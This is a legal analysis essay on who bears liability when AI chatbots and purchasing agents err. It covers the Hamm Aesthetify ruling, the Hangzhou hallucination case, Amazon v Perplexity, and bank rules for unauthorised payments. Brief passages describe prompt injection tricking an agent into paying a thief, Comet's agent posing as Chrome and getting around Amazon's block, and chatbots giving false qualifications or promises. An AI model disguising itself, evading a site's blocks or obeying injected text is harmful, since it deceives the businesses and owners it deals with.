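On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled on a chatbot run by Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments. Its two managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When someone asked about their qualifications, the chatbot called them medical specialists and gave three different titles in three answers. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and two of the titles do not exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the company and has published the judgment.

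Aesthetify argued that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate text from Aesthetify's website, and that the chatbot produced its answers autonomously, from statistical probabilities. A company might use the same defence for an AI purchasing agent. The court still held that the answers were Aesthetify's own conduct, because Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. The judges inferred this control from how easily Aesthetify had fixed the problem, by adding an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The same reasoning would count against a company that could have capped its AI agent's orders in the system settings but only wrote the cap into the agent's instructions.

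Aesthetify also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told, but the court disagreed. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more because they consider machines less prone to error, and that Aesthetify was unlikely to have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust. The judges left open whether the result would change if a user provoked the false answer with a leading question. This matters to shops because customers may keep pressing a chatbot until it offers a discount.

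The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay €260 for the association's warning letter. It awarded no damages, and the association did not have to show that anyone had lost money. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final in June 2026, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

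A Chinese court had earlier reached what looks like the opposite result. In June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose AI chat app about a university while helping a sibling apply (Li, 2026, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*). The app gave false information about a campus. When Liang objected, it repeated the error and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. After he showed it the official admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

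He lost. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report from China's court newspaper, give the court's four reasons for holding that the promise did not bind the app's developer:

- An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent or act as the developer's agent, representative or messenger.
- The developer had not used the model as a tool for setting or communicating an intention to pay.
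- Ordinary social and commercial expectations did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- The developer had given no outward sign that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

Liang's negligence claim failed too. The developer had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and had used common techniques to make answers more accurate. Liang produced no evidence of a loss. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025 and notes that the judgment was not public by February 2026, so the exact wording of these reasons is uncertain.

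### Whether the rulings conflict

The three rulings mostly concern different questions, so all three results could stand in one legal system. Rivers asked whether careless information had cost a customer money. The judges in Hamm asked whether a business had misled consumers, and the judges in Hangzhou asked whether a developer had promised to pay. The facts also differ. Air Canada and Aesthetify used chatbots on their own websites to describe their own businesses, and people can reasonably expect an airline to know its own refund rules. Liang's app was answering a question about a university its developer did not run.

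The courts seem to disagree about how far people may trust a chatbot. The Hangzhou court thought the uncertainty of AI output made it unreasonable to rely on the promise, while the Hamm court refused to assume that consumers are so cautious. The warnings in the Chinese app may partly explain the difference. Aesthetify does not appear to have relied on any warning on its website, so a German court might still give weight to a prominent warning.

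The Hangzhou court and the UK Taskforce also draw different conclusions from the fact that AI is not a legal person. In Hangzhou, this counted against Liang because it meant that nobody had made the promise. As Freshfields explains, the UK Taskforce instead concludes that responsibility must fall on people and companies. The Hangzhou court's second reason brings the two positions closer. A company that gives an AI agent a login for accepting suppliers' terms is using software to communicate its intention to buy, and the Chinese developer never used its software that way. The ruling would therefore be of little help to the company in the $180,000 example.

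DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Canadian and German cases as signs that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for chatbots on their websites. "Strictly liable" is a little too strong for *Moffatt*, because Rivers found Air Canada negligent, though on very little evidence about what it had done to check its chatbot. DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision as of June 2026. It adds that California's AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, still lets defendants dispute foreseeability and argue that others were also at fault.

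### What apparent authority would require

None of these rulings held a business to a deal that its chatbot had made, but such disputes are beginning to appear. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's buy-back offer because it was too good. A business can normally withdraw an offer that nobody has accepted, whoever made it. If the customer has already accepted, the business may argue that the chatbot had no authority to make the offer, and the customer would naturally reply that it had apparent authority.

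*Apparent Agency*, another of the Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions, requires that the company's words or actions caused the outsider to reasonably believe the agent had authority, and that the outsider relied on those words or actions to its detriment. The company can create this belief unintentionally, but the agent's own assurances do not count, so an AI agent's message that it may spend $250,000 does not by itself establish apparent agency. The supplier needs evidence of what the company itself said or did, such as an email introducing the agent as its buyer or a record of paying for the agent's earlier orders without complaint.

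What the outsider may reasonably believe depends on the job the company has visibly given the software. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that a company's branding and an official customer service role are enough to justify a customer's trust, because the customer cannot tell which promises the company has authorised. This is convincing for refund rules and modest discounts, but less so when the software makes large purchases, because suppliers are businesses and know that most companies limit what their buyers can sign for.

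#### Limits and disclaimers

An outsider who knew about a limit on the agent's authority cannot claim to have believed that the agent could exceed it, but publishing a limit somewhere does not mean the outsider knew about it. In *Moffatt*, the correct rule was one click away, but Rivers did not expect the customer to look for it. He might have expected more from a supplier negotiating a $180,000 contract. Such a supplier should at least read the purchasing terms the company sends. It would be harder to blame the supplier for missing a notice on a page of the company's website that it had no reason to visit.

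It is less clear that general disclaimers should protect a company. Hinojosa opposes letting businesses rely on them, because a company could then replace its staff with cheap software and leave customers to bear the losses from its mistakes. But the Hangzhou court gave real weight to warnings that AI output may be inaccurate. Hinojosa has the better argument where a company invites outsiders to deal with its software, since a supplier cannot tell from a warning that the software "may make mistakes" which orders to question. The argument goes too far, though, if it also covers notices of specific limits. A supplier who is notified that the agent cannot approve orders above $10,000 knows exactly when to call a person, and companies have always been free to announce such limits for human buyers.

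#### Whether agency law can apply to software at all

Desai and Riedl argue for applying agency law by analogy. In their account, disputes with outsiders depend on what the outsider knows about the relationship between principal and agent. A supplier faces the same uncertainty whether the buyer is a person or a program, and the company can remove it in either case by announcing a limit. The analogy can help companies as well as suppliers, because it gives companies a defence against a supplier that knew the limit.

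The argument against treating a program as a legal agent is that agency requires two persons and the agent's consent, which a program cannot give. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook, excludes programs even when they serve as intermediaries, and the Hangzhou court's first reason shows that a court may treat the lack of legal personality as decisive. Blycha and colleagues note that companies trying to escape a deal typically deny that any agency existed or argue that the agent exceeded its limits. Denying agency is unusually easy when the supposed agent is software.

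This objection is strongest against actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believed the company wanted. Apparent authority depends on the outsider's belief and the company's conduct, so a court could apply it without deciding whether software can believe or consent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) also leaves some room by defining apparent authority as a power held by "an agent or other actor". The drafters probably meant people who act for a company without being its agents, so a court that applied the test to software would be extending the law, but not by much.

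Rivers and the Hamm judges did not need to extend it, because they treated the chatbot's words as the company's own. That approach is enough when a business makes a false statement. It is less satisfactory for a purchase, because whether it is fair to hold the company to the deal depends partly on what the supplier knew.

### The $180,000 contract and the $10,000 limit

In the running example, the supplier saw a valid login, which the company had obtained and given to the agent. Software is an ordinary thing for a purchasing agent to buy, and the supplier knew of no limit. The company could have told the supplier about the limit but did not. Riedl and Desai consider the principal responsible for managing apparent authority, which shifts the risk away from the outsider.

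The company could reply that the supplier designed the portal. If every login can accept any terms, a login is better evidence of how the supplier set up its website than of what the company meant to allow. The company could also point to its past orders. If they had all been under $10,000, a sudden three-year commitment of $180,000 should perhaps have prompted the supplier to call. Without such a history, the supplier would probably win, though less easily than if it argued that the agent was merely the company's tool.

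This would be more complicated if the supplier's portal accepted the order automatically. Apparent authority requires a belief, and nobody at the supplier would have held any belief about the agent's authority when the contract was made. The court would have to ask what a reasonable supplier would have believed, or find a person whose beliefs could count instead, as the judges did in *Quoine*.

If the company had instead told the supplier about the $10,000 ceiling, the supplier could not rely on apparent authority. The company could refuse to pay the remaining $120,000 and demand the first $60,000 back. The supplier might still argue that the company itself had accepted the contract, using the AI agent as a tool. The company would then have to rely on the rules about mistakes that the other party knew of.

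The warning should have much the same effect if it came from the AI agent, because an agent's own statements can make a supplier's belief in its authority unreasonable. If the agent later reported that a manager had approved the order, the belief would still be unreasonable, because the supplier would again have only the agent's word. The supplier could try a misrepresentation claim like Moffatt's for its wasted costs, but it would have to explain why it trusted the agent about an exception to the agent's own limit when it could have called the manager.

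#### A month of use before the company objects

Suppose the supplier knew of no limit, but the court finds that the agent had no apparent authority. The company's staff used the software for a month before anyone objected. With a human buyer, the supplier would argue that the company had ratified the purchase.

It is uncertain whether a company can ratify an act by software. The American Law Institute describes a Ninth Circuit case about a text message advertisement that a marketing firm, AC Referral, had sent without authorisation. The plaintiff claimed that the defendants had ratified the firm's message. The court applied the Restatement's rule that a company cannot ratify an act by someone who neither was its agent nor claimed to be. A company could argue that it cannot ratify an act by software for the same reason. The supplier's best answer is that an AI agent that introduces itself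 as a named company's buyer does claim to act for that company, whether or not the law recognises it as an agent.

The supplier may not need ratification. If managers read the contract and let their staff keep using the software, a court could treat that as the company's own acceptance of the terms. The supplier might also rely on estoppel, which, according to Open Casebook, applies when a principal knows that an outsider wrongly believes an agent had authority and takes no reasonable steps to correct the belief. A finance manager who finds the contract on the second day and says nothing for the rest of the month fits that description, provided that the supplier meanwhile did something it would not otherwise have done, such as hiring a trainer for the company's staff.

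The outcome therefore depends on who at the company knew about the contract. A company that knowingly ratifies a deal normally has to accept the whole deal, so it would owe the full $180,000, not just the price of the month it used. If the staff who logged in had never seen the contract and no manager knew about it, the month of use would be much weaker evidence of ratification. The company would probably have to pay for what it had received, which is $5,000 at $60,000 a year, and could ask for the other $55,000 back.

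## Amazon v Perplexity: whose permission an agent needs to use a vendor's site

A supplier may not want AI agents on its website, even to make purchases. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been litigating this issue in American courts since November 2025. They disagree about who enters a website when an agent logs in to a customer's account, and whose consent that requires. Nobody in the case is trying to get out of a purchase.

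### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop in the user's Amazon account. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. The browser, not Perplexity's servers, requests each page from Amazon.

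Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and keep them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*. The terms therefore bar an agent from logging in to a customer's account, even at the customer's request. They define an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone, PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* reports. A company's purchasing agent would plainly fit that definition.

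Amazon's lawyer set out the company's account in a letter to Perplexity's chief executive (Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon alleges that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and that Perplexity agreed to stop. According to the letter, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store in August 2025, presenting itself as Chrome. Perplexity refused to label the agent, so Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

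Perplexity declined to use a distinctive "user-agent string", the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. A distinctive string would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity answered the lawsuit by saying that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

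### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar California statute. The CFAA punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going further into it than their authorization allows. It is a criminal law, but a business that loses at least $5,000 in a year because of such access can also sue.

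It is hard to say whose authorization counts when a customer willingly lets software into an account on a retailer's computers. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had blocked it and sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court held that "technological gamesmanship" does not excuse continued access once a site owner has revoked permission.

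On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (Courthouse News), and she did not treat the user's permission as a substitute for Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of the protected parts of the site and to destroy the customer data they had collected there.

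Perplexity asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong. She refused because Perplexity had based the figure on its whole market value, while the injunction affected only part of what Comet did (PPC Land, *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*). The injunction never took effect because stays suspended it during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*).

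### The Ninth Circuit's answer

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy, and suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers (Stockopedia). On August 4, the three judges held instead, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, that the user enters Amazon's computers and the Assistant is the user's tool.

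The judges reached this conclusion in two steps. First, the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Assistant therefore could not be the one accessing Amazon. Second, Perplexity did not access Amazon either, because accessing a computer means entering it, and Perplexity's servers did not communicate with Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions was not enough. The judges drew on a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and several other organisations for this technical description. EFF welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct.

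The judges reached their conclusion despite *Power Ventures*. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the court in that case focused on authorization and assumed that the defendant had accessed Facebook's servers. The California claim also failed. That state's statute defines access more broadly, but it still applies only to a person who accesses the computer or causes it to be accessed.

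The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), they feared that if Perplexity were treated as an intruder, its users could be guilty of a crime for helping it.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not convince the judges either. Amazon had complained that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, but the judges thought shoppers would blame the Assistant for this, since they had chosen to use it (SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026)). The judges vacated the injunction and sent the case back to the district court.

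The ruling is right about how a browser works, but it makes too much depend on how the software connects to the site. The user may only have named a product, while Perplexity's servers chose the steps that led to it. Someone who guides a burglar by phone never enters the house, but most people would still consider them involved. Eric Goldman, whose comments follow McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at what each provider does for its users. He expects that a provider would count as the one acting at some undefined point, and that results will be inconsistent.

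Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) likewise warns that the outcome could change if an agent had more autonomy or the developer's servers contacted the website directly. If a purchasing agent's browser runs in its developer's data centre, the developer's servers do contact the website directly, so the developer cannot safely assume that the ruling protects it.

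#### What has happened since

On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges (FindLaw). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Comet out and left the August ruling in place.

Amazon then returned to the district court with an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If Amazon could prove that those servers do contact its own, the ruling would lose its main factual basis. The August decision concerned only Amazon's chances of success on the evidence so far, so the district court could still reach a different result. Amazon has meanwhile also blocked Meta's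 Muse from its store.

### Three separate consents

Judge Chesney considered whether Amazon had consented, while the appeal judges considered who was accessing the site. They found that it was not Perplexity, so they did not need to decide whether a customer's consent can replace the site owner's. Patel (2026), in *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*, took the March order to mean that the merchant's prohibition prevails over the user's permission. That order is no longer in force, but no higher court has held the opposite.

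A company that buys through an agent on a supplier's portal needs consent of three kinds:

- The company's consent to what its agent does. This is the subject of the agent's instructions, and Patel would divide it further, because authority to browse or compare prices does not include authority to spend, accept terms or renew.
- The supplier's consent to the company's use of the portal, which the company normally gets by opening an account and agreeing to the supplier's terms.
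- The supplier's consent to automated tools. A supplier may welcome a company as a customer and still insist that a person does the ordering.

A working login shows that the supplier accepted the company as a customer, but not that the supplier allows software to place orders. Comet's users had Amazon accounts and wanted the Assistant to shop for them, so only Amazon's consent to the software was missing. In the $180,000 example, the company's own consent was missing. The supplier had issued the login, but the example doesn't specify whether the supplier's terms allow agents.

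### When the agent puts its user in breach

Perplexity won because the judges treated the user as the one who enters the site. That reasoning is unwelcome for a company with a purchasing agent, because the company is then the user. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. If the terms of a supplier's portal forbid agents and a company uses one anyway, the company has probably broken its contract with the supplier, even if the agent buys what it should. The agent's developer may never have agreed to those terms.

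More suppliers are likely to adopt such bans. Sheridan and colleagues, who advise retailers, recommend explicitly prohibiting automated agents. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent*, expect contract terms to become the main point of dispute. Banks can similarly prohibit customers from giving an agent their login. A company can't rely on its agent to notice these bans, so someone should read the portal's terms before the agent gets a password.

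The damages for a breach are uncertain. The data company hiQ had persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public pages from LinkedIn was not access without authorization under the CFAA. But LinkedIn later won on its user agreement, and the case ended in 2022 with an agreed judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban. Ropes & Gray cite this as proof that other claims can succeed where a CFAA claim fails. The judgment is a poor guide to the damages for one forbidden order, because hiQ had copied data and used fake profiles. A supplier that sold something at its usual price may have lost very little, so its damages could be small.

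A more realistic danger seems to be that the supplier will suspend the account. A company that has paid $60,000 for a year's software could lose access in the second month, and any refund would depend on the supplier's terms.

Goldman asks whether the supplier could also accuse the company of hacking, and the ruling leaves this open. The company has a fairly good defense. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may use a computer exceed their authorized access only if they obtain information from an area that is closed to them. Using the computer for an improper purpose isn't enough. A company that orders through its own account, in the ordinary part of the portal, hasn't entered a closed area. The appeal judges' reluctance to make criminals of Comet's users also helps the company.

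The answer is weaker if the supplier has written to the company to withdraw its consent and the company then disguises its agent as a person. The case then starts to resemble *Power Ventures*, with the company as the defendant. An agent that identifies itself as an agent may be blocked, but a blocked order costs the company much less than such a lawsuit.

Congress could change the rules. Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act of 2026, which would create a federal framework for consumer AI agents (The Regulatory Review). Because the bill is aimed at consumer agents, it might do little for a company's purchasing software.

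### Whether the purchase binds the user

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether users must pay for things their agents bought against their wishes. The judges limited their holding to "access" under the CFAA, on the facts before them, and said that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Suppliers may still cite the opinion because it calls the agent the user's tool, which seems to lend some support to holding the user to whatever the agent orders. But accessing a site is a different act from agreeing to a contract on it, and whether the order binds the company still depends on contract law and the statutes on automated contracts.

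A ban on agents could still affect that dispute. Suppose the portal's terms in the running example banned agents, and the company's agent logged in looking like an ordinary browser. The company would gain little by pointing to the ban, because it would be relying on its own breach to escape the contract. The supplier could also argue that, because it banned agents, it naturally assumed a human buyer had placed the order, and that a human with a valid login appears more likely to have authority than an unknown program.

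If the agent had identified itself and the supplier had still processed the order, the supplier could hardly complain afterwards that the agent had broken the ban. The supplier would also have known it was dealing with software, which slightly strengthens the company's argument that the supplier should have checked so large an order.

Only the supplier could choose to enforce its ban and cancel the contract, and it has little reason to give up a $180,000 sale. A company that never wanted the software would welcome the cancellation, because it would no longer owe the remaining $120,000 and would have to argue only about the $60,000 it had already paid.

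## Choice Escrow v BancorpSouth: unauthorised transfers from a company account

A company can try to recover an unauthorised payment from its bank as well as from the supplier who was paid. Choice Escrow and Land Title tried to recover $440,000 from its bank, BancorpSouth, after thieves wired the money from its account. It lost, mainly because it had twice turned down a safeguard that would probably have stopped them. The same rules apply when an AI agent sends money from an American company's bank account, though this case did not involve AI.

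Choice, a Missouri company, held buyers' money until property sales closed, then wired it to the sellers through the online banking system of its bank, BancorpSouth. According to *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), decided by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the bank offered four safeguards. Every user had a personal ID and password. Software asked security questions if it did not recognise the user's computer. Customers could cap their total daily transfers, which Choice declined to do. They could also choose dual control, which requires a second employee with a separate password to approve each transfer. Choice declined that too and signed a waiver acknowledging the risk.

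In November 2009, Choice forwarded the bank a warning about email scams and asked whether it could limit transfers abroad. The bank replied that it could not block only foreign transfers and recommended dual control. Choice refused again, explaining that one employee was often alone in the office. Later, an employee's computer picked up a virus that gave thieves the employee's password and let them imitate the computer. On March 17, 2010, they ordered a transfer of $440,000 to a bank in Cyprus. BancorpSouth carried it out, and attempts to recover the money failed.

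### Why Choice bore the loss

The dispute fell under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. Article 4A covers payment orders, which are instructions to a bank to pay someone a stated sum. It does not cover cheques, card payments or payments that a supplier collects from the company's account. Separate federal rules protect consumers.

Under Article 4A, the bank bears the loss from an unauthorised order unless it can show either that the order binds the customer under agency law or that the order passed a security procedure. A security procedure is the method a bank and its customer agree on for checking that orders come from the customer. Nobody at Choice had authorised the transfer, so BancorpSouth relied on its security procedure. The procedure had to be commercially reasonable, and the bank had to prove that it had acted in good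 faith and followed both the procedure and any written instructions from Choice.

The judges thought passwords and computer checks alone may have been too weak by 2010, because criminals had learned to get around them. But a court also counts a safeguard the customer refused, if the customer agreed in writing to be bound by orders that pass the weaker checks it preferred. Choice had refused dual control on those terms, so it counted in the bank's favour. The judges did not believe dual control would have been impractical for Choice, because the employee who was often alone had no authority to make transfers anyway, and a colleague could have given the second approval hours after the first.

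Choice also argued that bank staff should have reviewed each order. They might then have noticed the memo line "invoice:equipment", which was odd because an escrow company has little use for equipment. The judges thought it unrealistic to expect such reviews from a bank with about 400,000 customers. The amount did not stand out either, since Choice's transfers followed no pattern and ran up to a few hundred thousand dollars. The bank had not ignored an instruction about foreign transfers, because Choice had only asked a question. The judges also allowed BancorpSouth to seek its legal fees from Choice under an agreement Choice had signed.

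### Two cases in which banks did worse

Patco, a small construction company in Maine, used online banking mainly to pay its staff, normally on Fridays and always from its own office. Its largest payroll payment was $36,634.74. In May 2009, thieves used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to make six withdrawals totalling $588,851.26. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83 of this.

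According to the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the bank's software gave the first unauthorised withdrawal a risk score of 790 out of 1,000, when Patco's usual scores ran from 10 to 214, but nobody at the bank was monitoring the scores. The bank had also lowered the threshold for asking security questions from $100,000 to $1, which gave spying software on a customer's computer many more chances to record the answers. The court held that these failures together made the security procedure commercially unreasonable. It did not order a refund, but sent the case back to the trial court and left open what a customer must do to protect itself when its bank's procedure is inadequate.

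Like Choice, Experi-Metal, a Michigan manufacturer, had not asked for a second approver. In January 2009 its controller answered a scam email and typed his login details into a fake bank website. Over the next six and a half hours, thieves sent more than 90 payment orders totalling $1.9 million. They funded these partly with a $5 million overdraft on an account that was normally empty. Another bank raised the alarm at about 11:30 a.m., but Comerica, Experi-Metal's bank, did not end the thieves' online session until 2:05 p.m. It recovered all but $561,399.

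In *Experi-Metal, Inc. v. Comerica Bank* (2011), a federal trial judge in the Eastern District of Michigan found that Comerica's procedure was reasonable and that Comerica had followed it. Experi-Metal still won because good faith requires a bank to be honest and to observe reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing, and Comerica had produced no adequate evidence of what those standards were or that it had met them.

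Both companies benefited from predictable accounts, because the thefts looked nothing like their normal business. A company may lose this advantage if its AI agent regularly pays new suppliers, at any hour and several at a time. A burst of payments to strangers will then look normal, and the bank will have little reason to stop it.

### Whether the company authorised the payment

Suppose the agent in the running example sent the first $60,000 by ordering a wire transfer with its bank credential. Under section 4A-202(a), the order is the company's if the company authorised it or agency law otherwise binds the company to it. A human employee under the same $10,000 limit would have had no actual authority to send the money.

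The bank could argue that the agent had apparent authority. It has better evidence for this than the supplier does, because the company arranged with the bank for a credential that could send $250,000 a day. But the official comments, which the South Carolina General Assembly reprints in its version of Article 4A, explain that agency law seldom helps with electronic orders, because the bank sees only a message on a screen and does not rely on any particular person's authority. The bank could also argue that the agent is a tool, so the company itself sent the order. That argument seems weaker here than in a contract dispute, because the statute requires that the company "authorized" the order, and a company does not obviously authorise whatever its software does by mistake.

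Even if the payment was unauthorised, the company might not get a refund. The comments describe *Gatoil v. Forest Hill State Bank* (1986), in which a member of a joint venture ordered a transfer from the venture's account without authority. The money paid a debt that the venture owed, so the court refused to make the bank refund it. If the software contract binds the company, the $60,000 also went towards a debt the company owed, and the bank could make the same argument. The company would therefore do well to establish whether it owes the supplier before it sues the bank.

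If hidden text on a website tricked the agent into paying a thief, the argument from *Gatoil* does not apply, because the company owed the thief nothing. Actual authority is also even harder to find. The bank could still cite the valid credential as a sign of apparent authority, but it would rarely need to, because it can usually rely on its security procedure.

### Whether the order passed the bank's checks

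Under section 4A-202(b), a payment order that passes an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure binds the customer "whether or not authorized", provided the bank acted in good faith and followed the customer's instructions. The company would probably lose under this rule because its agent used a valid credential and stayed below the daily limit.

The company could challenge the security procedure, as Patco did, especially if the bank required only a password. But if the bank had offered dual control and the company had declined it in writing so that its agent could work unattended, the company's position would be very close to Choice's. According to the comments, a customer who insists on a riskier procedure because it is "more convenient or cheaper" cannot pass the loss to the bank, and convenience is the usual reason for giving an AI agent a bank credential.

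The company's $10,000 limit would have protected it if the company had given the limit to the bank as well as to the agent. The comments mention a maximum amount and a list of approved payees as restrictions a customer can impose. Under section 4A-202(b), a bank that accepts an order in breach of such a restriction cannot hold the customer to the order. The bank needs enough notice to act on the restriction, and it may disregard one that contradicts its written agreement with the customer. Choice's experience suggests wording the restriction as an instruction and getting the bank to confirm that it can comply.

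It is less clear whether a spending limit is part of the security procedure. The Eighth Circuit counted daily limits when it assessed BancorpSouth's safeguards, but Choice had not disputed this. The First Circuit agreed with a trial judge that withdrawal limits are not a security procedure. This should matter little to a company that has agreed on a limit with its bank, because the bank has to respect it either way.

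A recent amendment helps banks slightly by changing the reference to a bank's compliance with "the security procedure" to compliance with "the bank's obligations under the security procedure". The new wording took effect in July 2025 in Maine (the Maine Legislature's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*) and in June 2026 in New York, according to Counsel Stack, a legal database. Suppose the procedure requires an employee to confirm each transfer with a code, and the company has let its AI agent enter the code as well. Under the new wording, the bank can more easily argue that it met its own obligations and the company did not.

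Prompt injection is unlikely to change the outcome at this step. The thieves who robbed Choice had to steal a password and imitate one of its computers, but a manipulated agent already has the company's password and runs on its system, so its order passes the same checks as a proper one. The company would have to argue that the bank ignored warning signs, as Comerica did. A single $60,000 payment to a new software supplier probably isn't a warning sign, and a $3 payment like the one Zscaler's fake website requested certainly isn't.

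An attacker may also send an invoice that combines a real supplier's name with the attacker's account number. Under section 4A-207, the bank that receives the payment may rely on the number alone unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. The loss then falls on the company if its own bank can prove the company had notice of this practice, for example with a signed statement. This is another reason to check payees against known bank details before paying.

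*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, treats disputes between users and their banks as largely settled. It says that users who share their login with another person or an AI must normally accept the resulting payments, unless they had told the bank that permission was withdrawn or the bank broke its own security procedures. This is a fair prediction for most companies, but it makes the bank's position sound safer than it is, since Comerica had followed its procedure and still had to bear the loss.

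### Whether an AI agent is a "person"

Even after an order has passed a reasonable procedure, a company can recover the money under section 4A-203 if it proves that the order was "not caused, directly or indirectly, by a person" in one of two groups (the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*). The first is people the company had at any time entrusted with payment orders or the security procedure. The second is people who gained access to the company's "transmitting facilities", or who got information from a source the company controlled that helped them defeat the procedure. It makes no difference whether the company was at fault. This exception did not help Experi-Metal, because its own controller had given the thieves his login.

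The Uniform Commercial Code defines a person as an individual, a corporation or another legal or commercial entity, and an AI agent is none of these. The Ninth Circuit similarly decided that Perplexity's shopping assistant was not a person under the federal hacking statute. But if a court treated the AI agent as a person, the company could not use the exception to recover the $60,000, because it had entrusted the agent with payments.

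If the agent is not a person, the company could argue that software, not anyone in either group, caused the order. The bank would reply that an employee caused it indirectly, by giving the agent the credential and deciding what it could do. The company might answer that the comments are about people who commit fraud, and that this employee committed none. The bank probably has the better argument, because the company's reading would protect the company from mistakes by its own software but not from theft by its own staff. The drafters also wanted the loss to fall on the side where the security breach originated, and nothing had leaked from the bank.

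Prompt injection involves a human culprit, the attacker, and the company would have to prove that the attacker belongs to neither group. The attacker had no duties at the company and never learned the password. But the attacker steered software that could send payment orders, and a court might well regard that as gaining access to the company's transmitting facilities. If access means logging in, the company has a real chance on this point. It would still have to rebut the argument that its own employee caused the order indirectly, and it bears the burden of proof on every point.

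### Errors, cancellation and deadlines

Section 4A-205 covers three kinds of error: paying someone the sender did not intend to pay, paying too much, and sending the same order twice. It shifts the loss to the bank only if the bank and the customer had agreed on a procedure for detecting such errors, the customer followed it, and the bank would have caught the error if it had followed it too. Otherwise the customer has to pay the order and try to recover the money from the recipient.

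The section does not fit the $60,000 payment well. The agent paid the supplier it had chosen, in the amount it had agreed, and the example includes no procedure for detecting errors. The section would be more useful if the agent paid the same invoice twice. If the company and the bank had agreed that every order must carry a unique number, and the bank let a repeated number through, the bank would bear the loss of the second $60,000. If prompt injection led the agent to pay a thief, the company could argue that it never intended to pay that recipient. It would also need to show that the bank had failed to carry out an agreed check on unfamiliar account numbers.

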